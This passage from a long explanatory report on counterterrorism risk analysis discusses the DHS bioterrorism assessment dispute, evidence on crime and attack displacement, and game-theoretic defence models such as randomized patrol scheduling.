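| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender can improve protection against only one type of attack. Type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A, for elite and ordinary members alike. In the totals, however, type A looks about four times as likely to succeed, because elite members carried out most of the type A attacks. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. Here it makes protecting against type A seem wise, even if some attackers then switch to type B.

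Overall, 615 of the 2,111 attacks succeeded, or 29 per cent. If new defences led every attacker to switch to type B, an analyst using the totals would expect the success rate to fall to 11 per cent, but it would rise to 49 per cent if each group's success rates stayed the same.

The example does not explain why elite members nearly always chose type A when they apparently knew that type B worked better. They may have had reasons, such as cost or the damage each type does, that the table does not include. The 91 per cent success rate comes from only 11 attempts and might not hold for a thousand. An analyst who knew about the two groups could avoid the error by estimating each separately, and the DHS tree did distinguish four types of attacker. Without that knowledge, following Ezell's advice to reassess the probabilities after each new defence would not help, because the analyst would still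 be relying on the misleading totals.

Brown and Cox thought that defenders should still calculate. They recommended listing the different probabilities that attackers might act on, which they called an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case. The table applies this to their earlier example of an easier and a harder plan, with 60 and 30 per cent chances of success. It gives the expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attackers can find out before they choose.

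| What attackers can find out | Chance of attempting the easier plan | Chance of attempting the harder plan | Deaths if the defender concentrates on the easier plan | Deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 100% | 0% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the easier plan would work | 60% | 40% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 42% | 30% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

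Splitting the budget limits the worst outcome to 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for concentrating on the easier plan. But if the attackers can find out very little, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating. A defender who is nearly certain of this might reasonably prefer to concentrate, but that preference depends on a probability judgement about the attackers, which the worst-case method leaves out.

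Brown and Cox say the risk is lowest in the last row, because attackers who learn that neither plan would work do not attack. There are fewer attacks in that case, but they all succeed. Without any defence, the expected toll would be 720,000 deaths, compared with 600,000 if the attackers could find out very little.

### The exchange with Ezell

Ezell and Andrew Collins, another of the 2010 co-authors, responded in a letter, which Brown and Cox quoted and answered in the same issue. Ezell thought Brown and Cox had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts assessing the probability of an attack consider what terrorists know. DHS had already told the committee much the same. According to the department, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst's single figure might already allow for an adversary's reasoning.

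Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. This is true, but it doesn't establish how often attackers have a decisive secret. Intelligence agencies sometimes learn a lot about a group's plans, and then an expert's estimate may be better than one from a model that assumes much less.

Ezell also complained that "toy examples" did not show that the alternative methods would work for real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox answered that a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This was a sound defence of their criticism of the formula, but Ezell was also questioning the methods that would replace it. Brown and Cox named established techniques such as robust optimisation, a way to find choices that work well under many assumptions. They asserted that "better risk analysis is easy", but did not demonstrate this on a problem the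 size of the bioterrorism assessment.

The two sides also disagreed about how accurate experts are. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting as evidence that experts' probabilities for the actions of other nations, fighters and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting international crises, which had targets of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox replied by citing Sean O'Brien, who had found in an evaluation that very simple models could almost reach those targets by mostly predicting that current conditions would continue. Such models look accurate because conditions usually continue, but they miss every conflict that starts or ends.

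O'Brien's finding is a good reason to distrust an overall accuracy score for rare events, but he was evaluating statistical models, so it is weak evidence about estimates made by people. Tetlock did study people, but his experts were forecasting politics in general, not judging terrorists' choices with access to secret intelligence. Neither side produced a record of how well experts had predicted attackers' choices.

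Ezell's side never showed that the elicited probabilities were accurate enough to guide spending, or how experts should revise them for many possible defences. Brown and Cox left open how a defender should decide which possibilities belong in the uncertainty set. Including everything an attacker might know may make the worst case too extreme to be useful, but leaving out the less plausible possibilities requires someone to judge which those are.

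### Forecasts that change what they predict

Brown and Cox also described a problem that arises only if attackers learn the defender's forecast. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers see the ranking and avoid the top two, because the defender may be prepared for them, and the bottom two, because those may be too likely to fail. They carry out the middle one. The attacks ranked as most likely will not happen, whatever order the experts choose.

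A defender's analysis can also be self-fulfilling. If attackers have little idea what will work, they may attempt whichever attack the analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict the attack as well as an expert one.

Social scientists had already studied this problem in elections and markets. A published poll may lead voters to join the winning side or to rally behind the loser, and a price forecast may change what people buy and sell. A public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

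For an attack, let p be the published probability that attackers will choose site A, and let f(p) be the actual probability once they have read it. A self-consistent forecast is one for which f(p) = p. As an invented example, suppose that attackers prefer A but become less likely to choose it the more strongly the defender expects them there:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

If the defender publishes 0.9, the actual probability drops to 0.45. If the defender publishes 0.45, it becomes 0.675. But if the defender publishes 0.6, the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the forecast is correct.

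Such a forecast must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published figure never causes a jump in the response. Because f(p) is a probability, it is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 1 when p is 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. When there are more than two options, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

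Attackers who always choose the middle of the ranking break the continuity condition, because swapping two attacks on the list can change their choice completely. No ranking can correctly predict which attack they are most likely to choose. A population of attackers who differ in how they react may respond more smoothly, which would make a self-consistent forecast possible. There can also be more than one such forecast. When attackers follow the defender's ranking, a forecast that names any one of the five attacks as the most likely would be correct, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over another.

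A self-consistent forecast can be hard to find even when it has been proved to exist. The defender has to know f, which describes how attackers respond, and analysts of terrorism usually do not know it. Keeping the estimate secret partly avoids the problem. The 2006 assessment was originally classified, so terrorists could not look up its rankings, but they could still observe some of the defences the government built as a result. Brown and Cox's argument about attackers' knowledge also does not depend on publication.

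### What DHS did with the criticism

DHS rejected the committee's advice to stop using the assessment for decisions until it had corrected the faults. It noted that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had based the interim report on briefings, before it received the full assessment. DHS replied that it had sent copies of the assessment to the committee's chair and to Brown months before the interim report came out.

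DHS admitted to one of the alleged mathematical errors, which it had since corrected and which it said had no effect on the results. It also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model. The committee had criticised a type of model that tracks how an infection spreads through a population, but DHS said the 2006 assessment used it only for the six contagious agents. The department had proposed using it for all 28 agents in the 2008 edition.

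DHS said that a simpler analysis it ran alongside the event tree confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the tree's priorities. This suggests that most of the ranking did not depend on the choice between the two methods. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, since two analyses from the same programme could share mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

The committee and DHS also disagreed about how the results were presented. DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so readers could see an agent's share of the risk but not the number of deaths to expect. The committee objected that officials need to know roughly how large a risk is to decide how much to spend on it. DHS answered that officials at the White House and in the department had wanted relative figures, and that removing the division would be as simple as pushing a button. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,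 a research and advocacy group, later made a similar complaint. It acknowledged that the DHS process was a significant computational advance, but said the process gave no indication of how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

DHS said that it had already adopted several of the recommendations in its 2008 assessment, and it had budgeted for work on decision models of bioterrorism in the 2009 financial year. Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes in the 2008 assessment affected their criticisms, and in 2010 the later committee still considered DHS's planned changes too small.

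## What attackers did when defences changed

Biological attacks are too rare to show how attackers respond to a new defence. Burglaries, hijackings and card frauds are common enough for researchers to count them before and after a new defence and look for displacement, meaning what offenders did instead. The results range from almost no displacement to enough that it may have cancelled the defence's whole benefit.

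### Telling displacement from deterrence

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, Guerette (2009) classifies displacement by what the offender changes. A burglar who finds one street too well guarded may go to another, come back at a different hour, break into shops instead of houses, force the front door instead of the back, or take up robbery. Some criminologists also include a change of offender, such as when a new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner. Guerette calls this replacement, because nobody has changed their behaviour to get round a defence, though the people who live near that corner are still no safer.

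A defence can also protect targets that it doesn't cover, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. Offenders seldom know exactly which streets have extra patrols or better locks, so they may avoid neighbouring streets too. Guerette's example is a project against shop burglary that also reduces shoplifting.

A fall in attacks on the protected target could come with displacement, deterrence or diffusion. It could also reflect a general fall in crime or the arrest of a few busy offenders. To separate these explanations, researchers need crime counts from the protected area, from a buffer area where displaced crime would probably go, and from a similar control area too far away for the defence to affect. In the following invented example, a town fits better locks in one district.

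| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without the locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected district | 200 | 100 | 180 | −80 |
| Buffer | 100 | 120 | 90 | +30 |
| Control | 500 | 450 | 450 | 0 |

Burglary fell by 10 per cent in the control area, so we would expect the same percentage fall in the other two areas without any new locks. The protected district had 80 fewer burglaries than expected and the buffer had 30 more, so the displaced share is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent. Ignoring the control area would mean comparing the buffer's rise of 20 with the protected district's fall of 100, which gives a share of only 20 per cent.

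Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, devised a standard version of this calculation, the weighted displacement quotient. If A, B and C are the counts in the protected, buffer and control areas, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, then:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

In the example, the figure is −0.375. A negative figure means displacement, a positive one means diffusion, and one below −1 means displacement outweighed the gain. Bowers and Johnson apply this reasoning only where crime fell in the protected area, since otherwise there was nothing to displace.

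That leaves 50 burglaries that the locks seem to have prevented outright. The researchers can only infer deterrence from burglaries that did not reappear where they looked, so a study that looks in too few places will overestimate it. A buffer that is too small will miss offenders who travelled further, but one that is too large makes displacement hard to detect. Thirty extra burglaries are noticeable in an area that has 100 a year, but not in one that has 5,000. Guerette adds that some displacement is undetectable in practice, because offenders move to places whose police don't share data or to crimes that victims rarely report.

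Counting crimes is also not enough when the new crimes differ from the old ones. Guerette calls displacement benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign if it makes matters worse.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

From 1968 to 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize American airliners 124 times. By 5 January 1973, the US government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and only ten more by the autumn of 1976.

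*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, by the economist William Landes (1978), estimated how many hijackings the new measures had prevented. Landes used quarterly figures from before the searches to relate the number of hijackings to the hijackers' chances of capture and prison and to the length of their sentences. He then predicted how many hijackings there would have been after 1972 without compulsory searches or any further rise in the chance of capture. His regressions predicted 41 to 60 more than the 11 that took place, though his conclusion gives the upper figure as 67.

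Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968 to 1972 to 56 in the following four years, so hijacking might simply have gone out of fashion. When Landes included foreign hijackings as a measure of the fashion, his estimate fell to between 41 and 50, but most of the apparent effect of deterrence remained. He also checked whether American arrests and sentences predicted hijackings abroad, as they might if the American pattern were a coincidence, and found no significant effect.

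It is harder to say which measure caused the reduction in hijackings. On 15 February 1973, six weeks after the deadline for the searches, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Landes attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to the risk of being stopped before boarding, and the rest to a greater chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. Both the agreement and the searches could have increased that chance.

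Landes describes hijackers who copied a new method and then abandoned it. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and neither he nor the money had been found when Landes wrote. Seventeen more hijackers demanded a ransom and a parachute. Police or airline staff captured or killed all of them, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before the searches became compulsory. A change to the aircraft's rear doors had also made jumping more dangerous. In this case, the obvious explanation for the end of the attempts is that people saw the method fail.

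Later work supports the main result. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes as time passes without one. They found that hijacking attempts overall became less likely after airports installed metal detectors and posted law enforcement officers at checkpoints.

But Landes counted only hijackings. If a group that would have seized an aircraft kidnapped a diplomat instead, his method would record a hijacking deterred. To find such a switch, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed several kinds of transnational attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Their method, a vector autoregression with interventions, has this general form:

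yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + Bdₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a list of counts for quarter t, one for each kind of attack. The A terms allow each count to depend on the recent history of all the others. The variable dₜ is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards, so B measures how much each kind of attack rose or fell when the policy began. The last term, eₜ, is what the model does not explain. If B is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, attackers may have switched from one to the other.

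Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages inside a building increased. When governments fortified embassies, there were fewer such sieges in the long run but more assassinations.

The move away from embassies made attacks more harmful. In a later paper, *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, Enders and Sandler (2001) note that attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas attackers now killed staff who had left the secure grounds. According to the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concluded that there may have been fewer incidents but with greater harm to people. Counting only incidents would therefore have made the fortifications look successful.

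CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. Taken literally, these figures imply a displaced share of 109 per cent. But the combined effect was not statistically significant, so the studies do not establish either that security reduced the total number of attacks or that it left the total unchanged. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their evidence partly overlaps.

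The Cuban treaty and the compulsory searches both date from the first quarter of 1973, so an effect that begins in that quarter may come from either of them, or from something else that changed then. Lum and her colleagues found few better studies. Public Safety Canada, in a summary of a systematic review of counter-terrorism, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations.

Landes's findings and those of Enders and Sandler may also both be right, because the studies covered different people. In 1969, 96 per cent of those who hijacked American airliners were trying to reach Cuba, many of them for a free journey or to escape prosecution, and an assassination would not have got them there. The groups in Enders and Sandler's data had political aims, and a kidnapping could win them publicity or concessions much as a hijacking could.

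### Crime-prevention schemes

There is much more evidence on ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that made particular crimes harder or riskier. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, so they had more than 570 checks to classify.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
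|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Across all the checks, diffusion was as common as displacement, and people often summarise the findings that way. But almost half the checks concerned movement to another place, which is the kind of movement researchers have studied most and the one with the most favourable results. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 84 (28 per cent) and diffusion in 52 (17 per cent).

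The 26 per cent is the share of checks in which someone saw signs of displacement, however large or small, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed for a confident answer. Most did not allow reviewers to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented.

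Thirteen of the studies had suitable data on movement between places. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the schemes still did some good. Guerette reports that in another review, by John Eck, 30 of 33 studies found little or no displacement. Researchers examined 383 buffer zones in a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods and found diffusion in 23 per cent, displacement in 2 per cent and neither in the rest.

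These results might hold only for schemes covering a few streets. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, therefore looked at 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas. They too found displacement uncommon, although none of the studies assigned schemes to areas at random.

### Why the results differ

The effort of switching explains some of the variation. A casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. After police closed streets and patrolled heavily around a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had been selling sex because it was an easy way to earn money, and stopped when it became harder. Guerette expects more persistence from career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs. In interviews that Trevor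 Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary.

How closely the alternatives resemble the blocked attack matters at least as much. Walter Enders said in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorists whose costs rise for one type of attack will move to "other similar types". In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that offenders had switched to them.

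When Britain and other countries replaced magnetic-stripe bank cards with chip cards, fraud shifted from shops towards purchases made by telephone or online. A chip is much harder to copy than a stripe, and where shops also ask for a PIN, a stolen card is of little use at the till. Neither obstacle applies to remote purchases, where the buyer only has to supply the card's details, so fraudsters could keep using stolen details there. Some of the increase in remote fraud would have happened anyway, because online shopping was growing quickly, and a simple comparison of fraud before and after chip cards cannot separate the two causes.

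Specialised skills can make it harder or easier for offenders to adapt. Someone who knows only how to forge cheques may have nothing else to turn to once banks can detect the forgeries. But a specialist may find it easiest to learn a new version of the same crime, as card fraudsters did. Guerette argues that offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so displacement should be strongest close to the original crime and fade with distance. This is plausible, but he warns that few studies have tested it directly.

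Offenders may need months to find a new method, yet most evaluations follow a scheme for less than two years. When Kate Bowers and colleagues studied gates that blocked access to the backs of houses, they found that burglars began to use the front more often, but not immediately. Burglary in the area still fell a great deal. To detect both effects, an evaluation had to run long enough to see the change of method and also measure the total number of burglaries.

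### What to put in a model

Defences often do more than move attacks around. Many schemes reduced crime in the protected area without a matching rise nearby, and the hijackers who hoped to parachute away with a ransom gave up the method after it stopped working. Political terrorism may be an exception, because the airport studies are compatible with other attacks fully replacing those prevented. Displacement was also significant for embassies and bank cards, where attackers had a close substitute. The evidence that displacement is negligible comes mainly from studies of nearby streets.

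An analyst can express what remains uncertain with two numbers. Let N be the number of attacks that a defence prevents at the protected target, and L the average loss from each. Let D be the displaced share, and h the harm done by a displaced attack relative to an original one. Then:

Loss avoided = N × L × (1 − D × h)

If half the attacks move and each does twice as much harm as before, D × h is 1 and the defence has not reduced total harm. If D is negative, unprotected targets have become safer too.

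For burglary and street crime, the reviews support trying values of D from somewhat below 0 to somewhat below 1. The lower values are more plausible when offenders are casual and other targets are unfamiliar or far away. For organised groups that have a close substitute, the analyst should try the full range from 0 to slightly above 1. These ranges are for testing whether a decision changes. They are not confidence intervals, and they apply only to the first year or two. The analyst should consider h separately, because most of the studies counted crimes without weighing their seriousness.

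Neither number applies to an attack nobody has seen. Enders and Sandler could detect a move from hijackings to assassinations because both were already in their data. A new method has no earlier count to compare with, and the harm from past attacks may be no guide to the harm it does. According to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*, 305 hijackings worldwide killed 46 people in the five peak years before 1973, or about one for every seven hijackings. An analyst relying on those figures would have considered any shift from assassination to hijacking benign, but on September 11, 2001, four hijackings killed almost 3,000 people.

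## Modelling the attacker as someone who picks the best option

For an attack that nobody has tried, an analyst can list what attackers are able to do, estimate how much damage each option would cause, and assume they choose the most damaging one. The committee that criticised DHS's bioterrorism model in 2008 proposed replacing the model's fixed attack probabilities with calculations of this kind.

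### The smallest worst loss

In the earlier example, before the defender does anything, an attack on A causes 500 units of damage on average and an attack on B causes 300. Suppose the defender can strengthen only one target, which would reduce the damage to 100 for A or 60 for B. Attackers who want to do the most damage will attack whichever target the defender didn't strengthen. Strengthening A is therefore better, because they will then cause 300 units of damage at B instead of 500 at A.

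In general, the defender solves:

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

Here L(d, a) is the expected loss from attack a against defence d. For each defence, the analyst finds the attack with the largest expected loss, then picks the defence for which that loss is smallest. The defender moves first because large defences are hard to hide. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, argue that a government cannot hide from its taxpayers the spending needed to protect a whole country, and so cannot hide it from terrorists either.

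*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a defender with several sites should divide a budget against chance and against a strategic attacker, assuming that each extra unit of spending at a site has the same effect as the last. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic attacker.

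Suppose the defender has six units of protection to divide between sites A and B, and each unit lowers the loss from an attack at that site by 50. The table compares a random hazard that strikes A 60 per cent of the time with an attacker who picks the worse-protected site.

| Units spent on A and B | Loss if A is hit | Loss if B is hit | Average loss from the random hazard | Loss from the attacker |
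|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 200 | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| 5 and 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 3.75 and 2.25 | 312.5 | 187.5 | 262.5 | 312.5 |

Spending everything on A is best against the random hazard, and moving one unit to B is best against the attacker. The last row shows the money divided in proportion to the original losses of 500 and 300, which here does worse than the other two allocations against both threats. Golany and colleagues found that neither of their solutions matched the common practice of proportional allocation.

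### The three models proposed in 2008

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, describes the three models. The committee did not expect any one of them to be a complete solution.

The simplest model is a decision tree, which keeps most of DHS's event tree but replaces the attackers' chance branches with choices, where they take the branch with the highest expected damage. Suppose they can choose agent X, which they have a 20 per cent chance of producing and which would kill 1,000 people, or agent Y, which they have an 80 per cent chance of producing and which would kill 100. The expected deaths are 200 for X and 80 for Y, so they choose X. If the government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the deaths from a successful X attack to 300, the expected deaths from X fall to 60 and the attackers switch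 to Y. The vaccine has therefore reduced expected deaths from 200 to 80. An event tree that gave each agent a fixed 50 per cent chance of being chosen would show a fall from 140 to 70, understating both the original risk and the value of the vaccine.

The committee's tree also drops two stages of DHS's model, on how often groups attack and whether they attack repeatedly, because these were the hardest to supply with data. The tree therefore gives only the damage to expect if someone attacks, and analysts need another source for the chance that anyone will.

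Brown and his co-authors contributed the second model, a three-level optimisation. It adds a stage after the attack, in which the defender limits the damage with whatever earlier spending has made available, such as a stock of vaccine:

min over d of [ max over a of ( min over m of L(d, a, m) ) ]

The new term m is the response. In a small example by Brown and colleagues, a defender with a budget of 3 units faces three possible attacks. The best defence within this budget lowers the expected damage from each attack and makes two responses possible. The responders do not know which attack has happened, so they must decide in advance how to divide their effort.

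| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best defence, no response | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| All effort on response 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| All effort on response 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Effort split evenly | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

An even split is best because it leaves attackers nothing to gain by favouring attack 2 over attack 3. The optimisation also gives the attackers' best plan, which is to choose each of those attacks with 50 per cent probability. This mix is the hardest to defend against, but it is a forecast only if real attackers think the way the model assumes.

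A cheaper defence in the same example costs 2 units and reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 to 5 and 7, but leaves attack 1 at 10. If the three attacks were equally likely, buying it would lower the average damage from 10 to about 7.3. But an attacker who can choose will pick attack 1, so the defence achieves nothing unless the defender can also respond afterwards, in which case the worst case drops only to 9.

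The third model, from Banks and Anderson's *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, is a game in which nobody knows the costs exactly. Their example is smallpox. The government can stockpile vaccine, stockpile it and add a system for detecting outbreaks, do both and vaccinate key personnel, or vaccinate nearly everyone in advance. There may be no attack, one small attack or a coordinated attack on several cities. Each pairing of a defence with an attack scenario has a cost, which makes a table of twelve. Banks and Anderson drew these costs at random from ranges based on conversations with experts. For instance, they assumed that the detection system would raise about one false alarm a month, at roughly $500,000 each. They then found the best defence for that table and repeated the process 100 times.

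They used two rules to choose the best defence. One was the worst-case rule from game theory. The other assumed attack probabilities, such as a 95 per cent chance of no attack if the government only stockpiled vaccine, and picked the defence with the lowest average cost.

| Defence | Times best under the worst-case rule | Times best with assumed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 9 | 96 |
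| Add outbreak detection | 24 | 2 |
| Also vaccinate key personnel | 26 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone | 41 | 2 |

The two rules disagree because the assumed probabilities make "no attack" by far the most likely outcome, but an opponent who wants to maximise the government's costs is very unlikely to choose it. Banks and Anderson offered the exercise as an illustration of the method. Their data were unvalidated, and they valued a life at $750,000 in one part of the analysis and $2.86 million in another, so the exercise doesn't settle how to prepare for smallpox. But it shows how much the result can depend on whether an analyst counts the possibility that nobody attacks.

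In 2011, Jason Merrick and Gregory Parnell compared probabilistic and intelligent-adversary methods more broadly. Models that derive the attackers' choices still rely on experts' judgements about the attackers, as DHS had objected, and an error about what the attackers want will affect every result.

### One guard and two targets

A wall stays where it is, but a guard can move. Suppose that an unguarded attack still costs 500 at A and 300 at B, and that one guard stops any attack at the place where he stands. If he always guards A, attackers go to B and the loss is 300. Now let him guard A on a random share p of days and B on the others. The expected losses are:

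Attack on A: 500 × (1 − p)

Attack on B: 300 × p

Guarding A more often lowers the average loss from an attack on A but raises the average loss from an attack on B. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens when p is 500 ÷ 800, or 62.5 per cent. An attack on either target then causes an average loss of 187.5, so the defender has cut the worst average loss by more than a third without adding guards.

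This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker responds after observing it. The policy here is a set of odds, and the result holds only if attackers know at most those odds, not where the guard will be on a given day. If they can see where the guard is before they strike, they will always attack the other target, and the average loss will be 0.625 × 300 + 0.375 × 500 = 375, which is worse than leaving the guard at A every day.

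Randomising also has a disadvantage if the attackers are not strategic. If they choose between A and B by tossing a coin, always guarding A leaves an average loss of 150, compared with 187.5 for the random schedule. Golany and colleagues found the same contrast for budgets.

When both sides can choose odds, it no longer matters who commits first. If the attackers had to announce their odds, they would do best to attack A 37.5 per cent of the time. The guard would then do equally well at either target, and the loss would again be 187.5. Brown and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which lets an analyst reorder and combine stages if each choice can be a mixture. They suggested using it to simplify DHS's 18-stage tree, because at the time nobody could solve a problem with even three alternating stages of all-or-nothing choices.

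The simplification can give attackers more power than they have. Brown and his co-authors think it may do little harm when the attackers load a pathogen onto a truck and the defender then decides whether to block the roads, because a roadblock stops the truck whatever it carries. It does much more harm when the defender is deciding whether to use a vaccine, because swapping the stages would commit the defender to using it before anyone knew whether the attackers had released the pathogen.

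The guard example also assumes directly opposed interests, meaning that attackers value each target by the loss it would cause the defender. Suppose instead that they value B at 500 and A at 300. A defender who knew this could guard A slightly more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and attackers would then choose B, where the loss would be only about 112.5. But if the defender was wrong and they cared most about A, they would attack A and the loss would be about 312.5. Guarding A 62.5 per cent of the time keeps the loss at 187.5 in either case, so it is a reasonable choice for a defender who knows little about the attackers' aims.

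### Random patrols in practice

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues built scheduling software based on games of this kind. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which has far more flights to protect than marshals, used another version to choose which international flights to put marshals on. In 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a third version to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston.

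These problems are much larger than the guard example. A marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so the software must choose among whole trips. At Los Angeles, the designers allowed for several types of attacker who valued the terminals differently. The police and other agencies still had to supply the target values, so the schedules could be no better than those judgements.

The schedules were hard to evaluate because there were almost no attacks to count. Researchers ran simulations to compare them with simpler random schedules and with schedules that staff had drawn up by hand. These simulations mostly test the mathematics, since a schedule designed for a maximising attacker should do well against a simulated one. In Boston, a Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent than the old ones. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because the team could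 notice weaknesses the designers had left out of the model, but it is still a judgement by people on the defender's side.

The Coast Guard system also dropped the assumption that attackers always find the best target. It used *quantal response*, a model in which better options are more likely but not certain. If Uᵢ is the value of target i to the attacker, then:

P(attack on i) = exp(λUᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

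λ measures how accurately attackers choose. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking the best target. Suppose the guard is at A on 70 per cent of days, so that an attack is worth 150 at A and 210 at B. An attacker who always picks the best target chooses B, for a loss of 210. If λ is 0.01, attackers choose B about 65 per cent of the time and the average loss is about 189. If they choose at random, the average loss is 180.

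Analysts have to estimate λ from behaviour because theory does not give its value. In experiments by Tambe's group, people who played attackers in online games often failed to choose the best target, and schedules that allowed for their mistakes tended to do better than schedules that assumed attackers always choose it. The group later modelled attackers as weighing the chance of capture, the reward and the penalty separately, and estimated those weights from data too. However, the players were not terrorists and had little at stake.

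Poaching provides better data, because rangers find snares far more often than airport police find bombs. Tambe's group worked with conservationists to fit models of poachers' behaviour to years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In field tests, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas the models rated as high-risk than in those rated low-risk. The models therefore seem to predict, to some extent, where poachers go, but this result does not show that the patrols reduced poaching. The records are also incomplete, since rangers can find snares only where they walk.

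### Objections to the maximising attacker

Barry Ezell and his co-authors, who defended experts' probabilities in the dispute over DHS's model, were among those who doubted that real attackers resemble the one in these models. One objection is that attackers often do not know the defences. For example, a government may be able to hide how quickly it could distribute a vaccine, though it can hardly hide a new airport checkpoint.

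In the guard example, attackers who know less cannot do more damage per attack, because an attack on either target does 187.5 in damage whatever they believe. Attackers' ignorance can even help the defender. In the three-attack example, attackers who knew about the defence but not the responses would choose attack 2, which appears to do 8 units of damage. A defender who anticipated this could put all the effort into response 2 and reduce the damage to 6 units instead of 6.5. The limit applies only to damage per attack, though. There may be more attacks, because a hidden defence deters nobody.

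Whether secrecy helps depends on what the defender is hiding. Brown and colleagues note that if a response reduces the damage from every attack by the same percentage, concealing it will not change which attack looks best. They would advertise such a response to try to deter attackers. They suggest hiding a response that works much better against some attacks than others, so that attackers may choose an option the defender can handle. They add that real attackers' reactions to any secrecy policy are extremely hard to predict.

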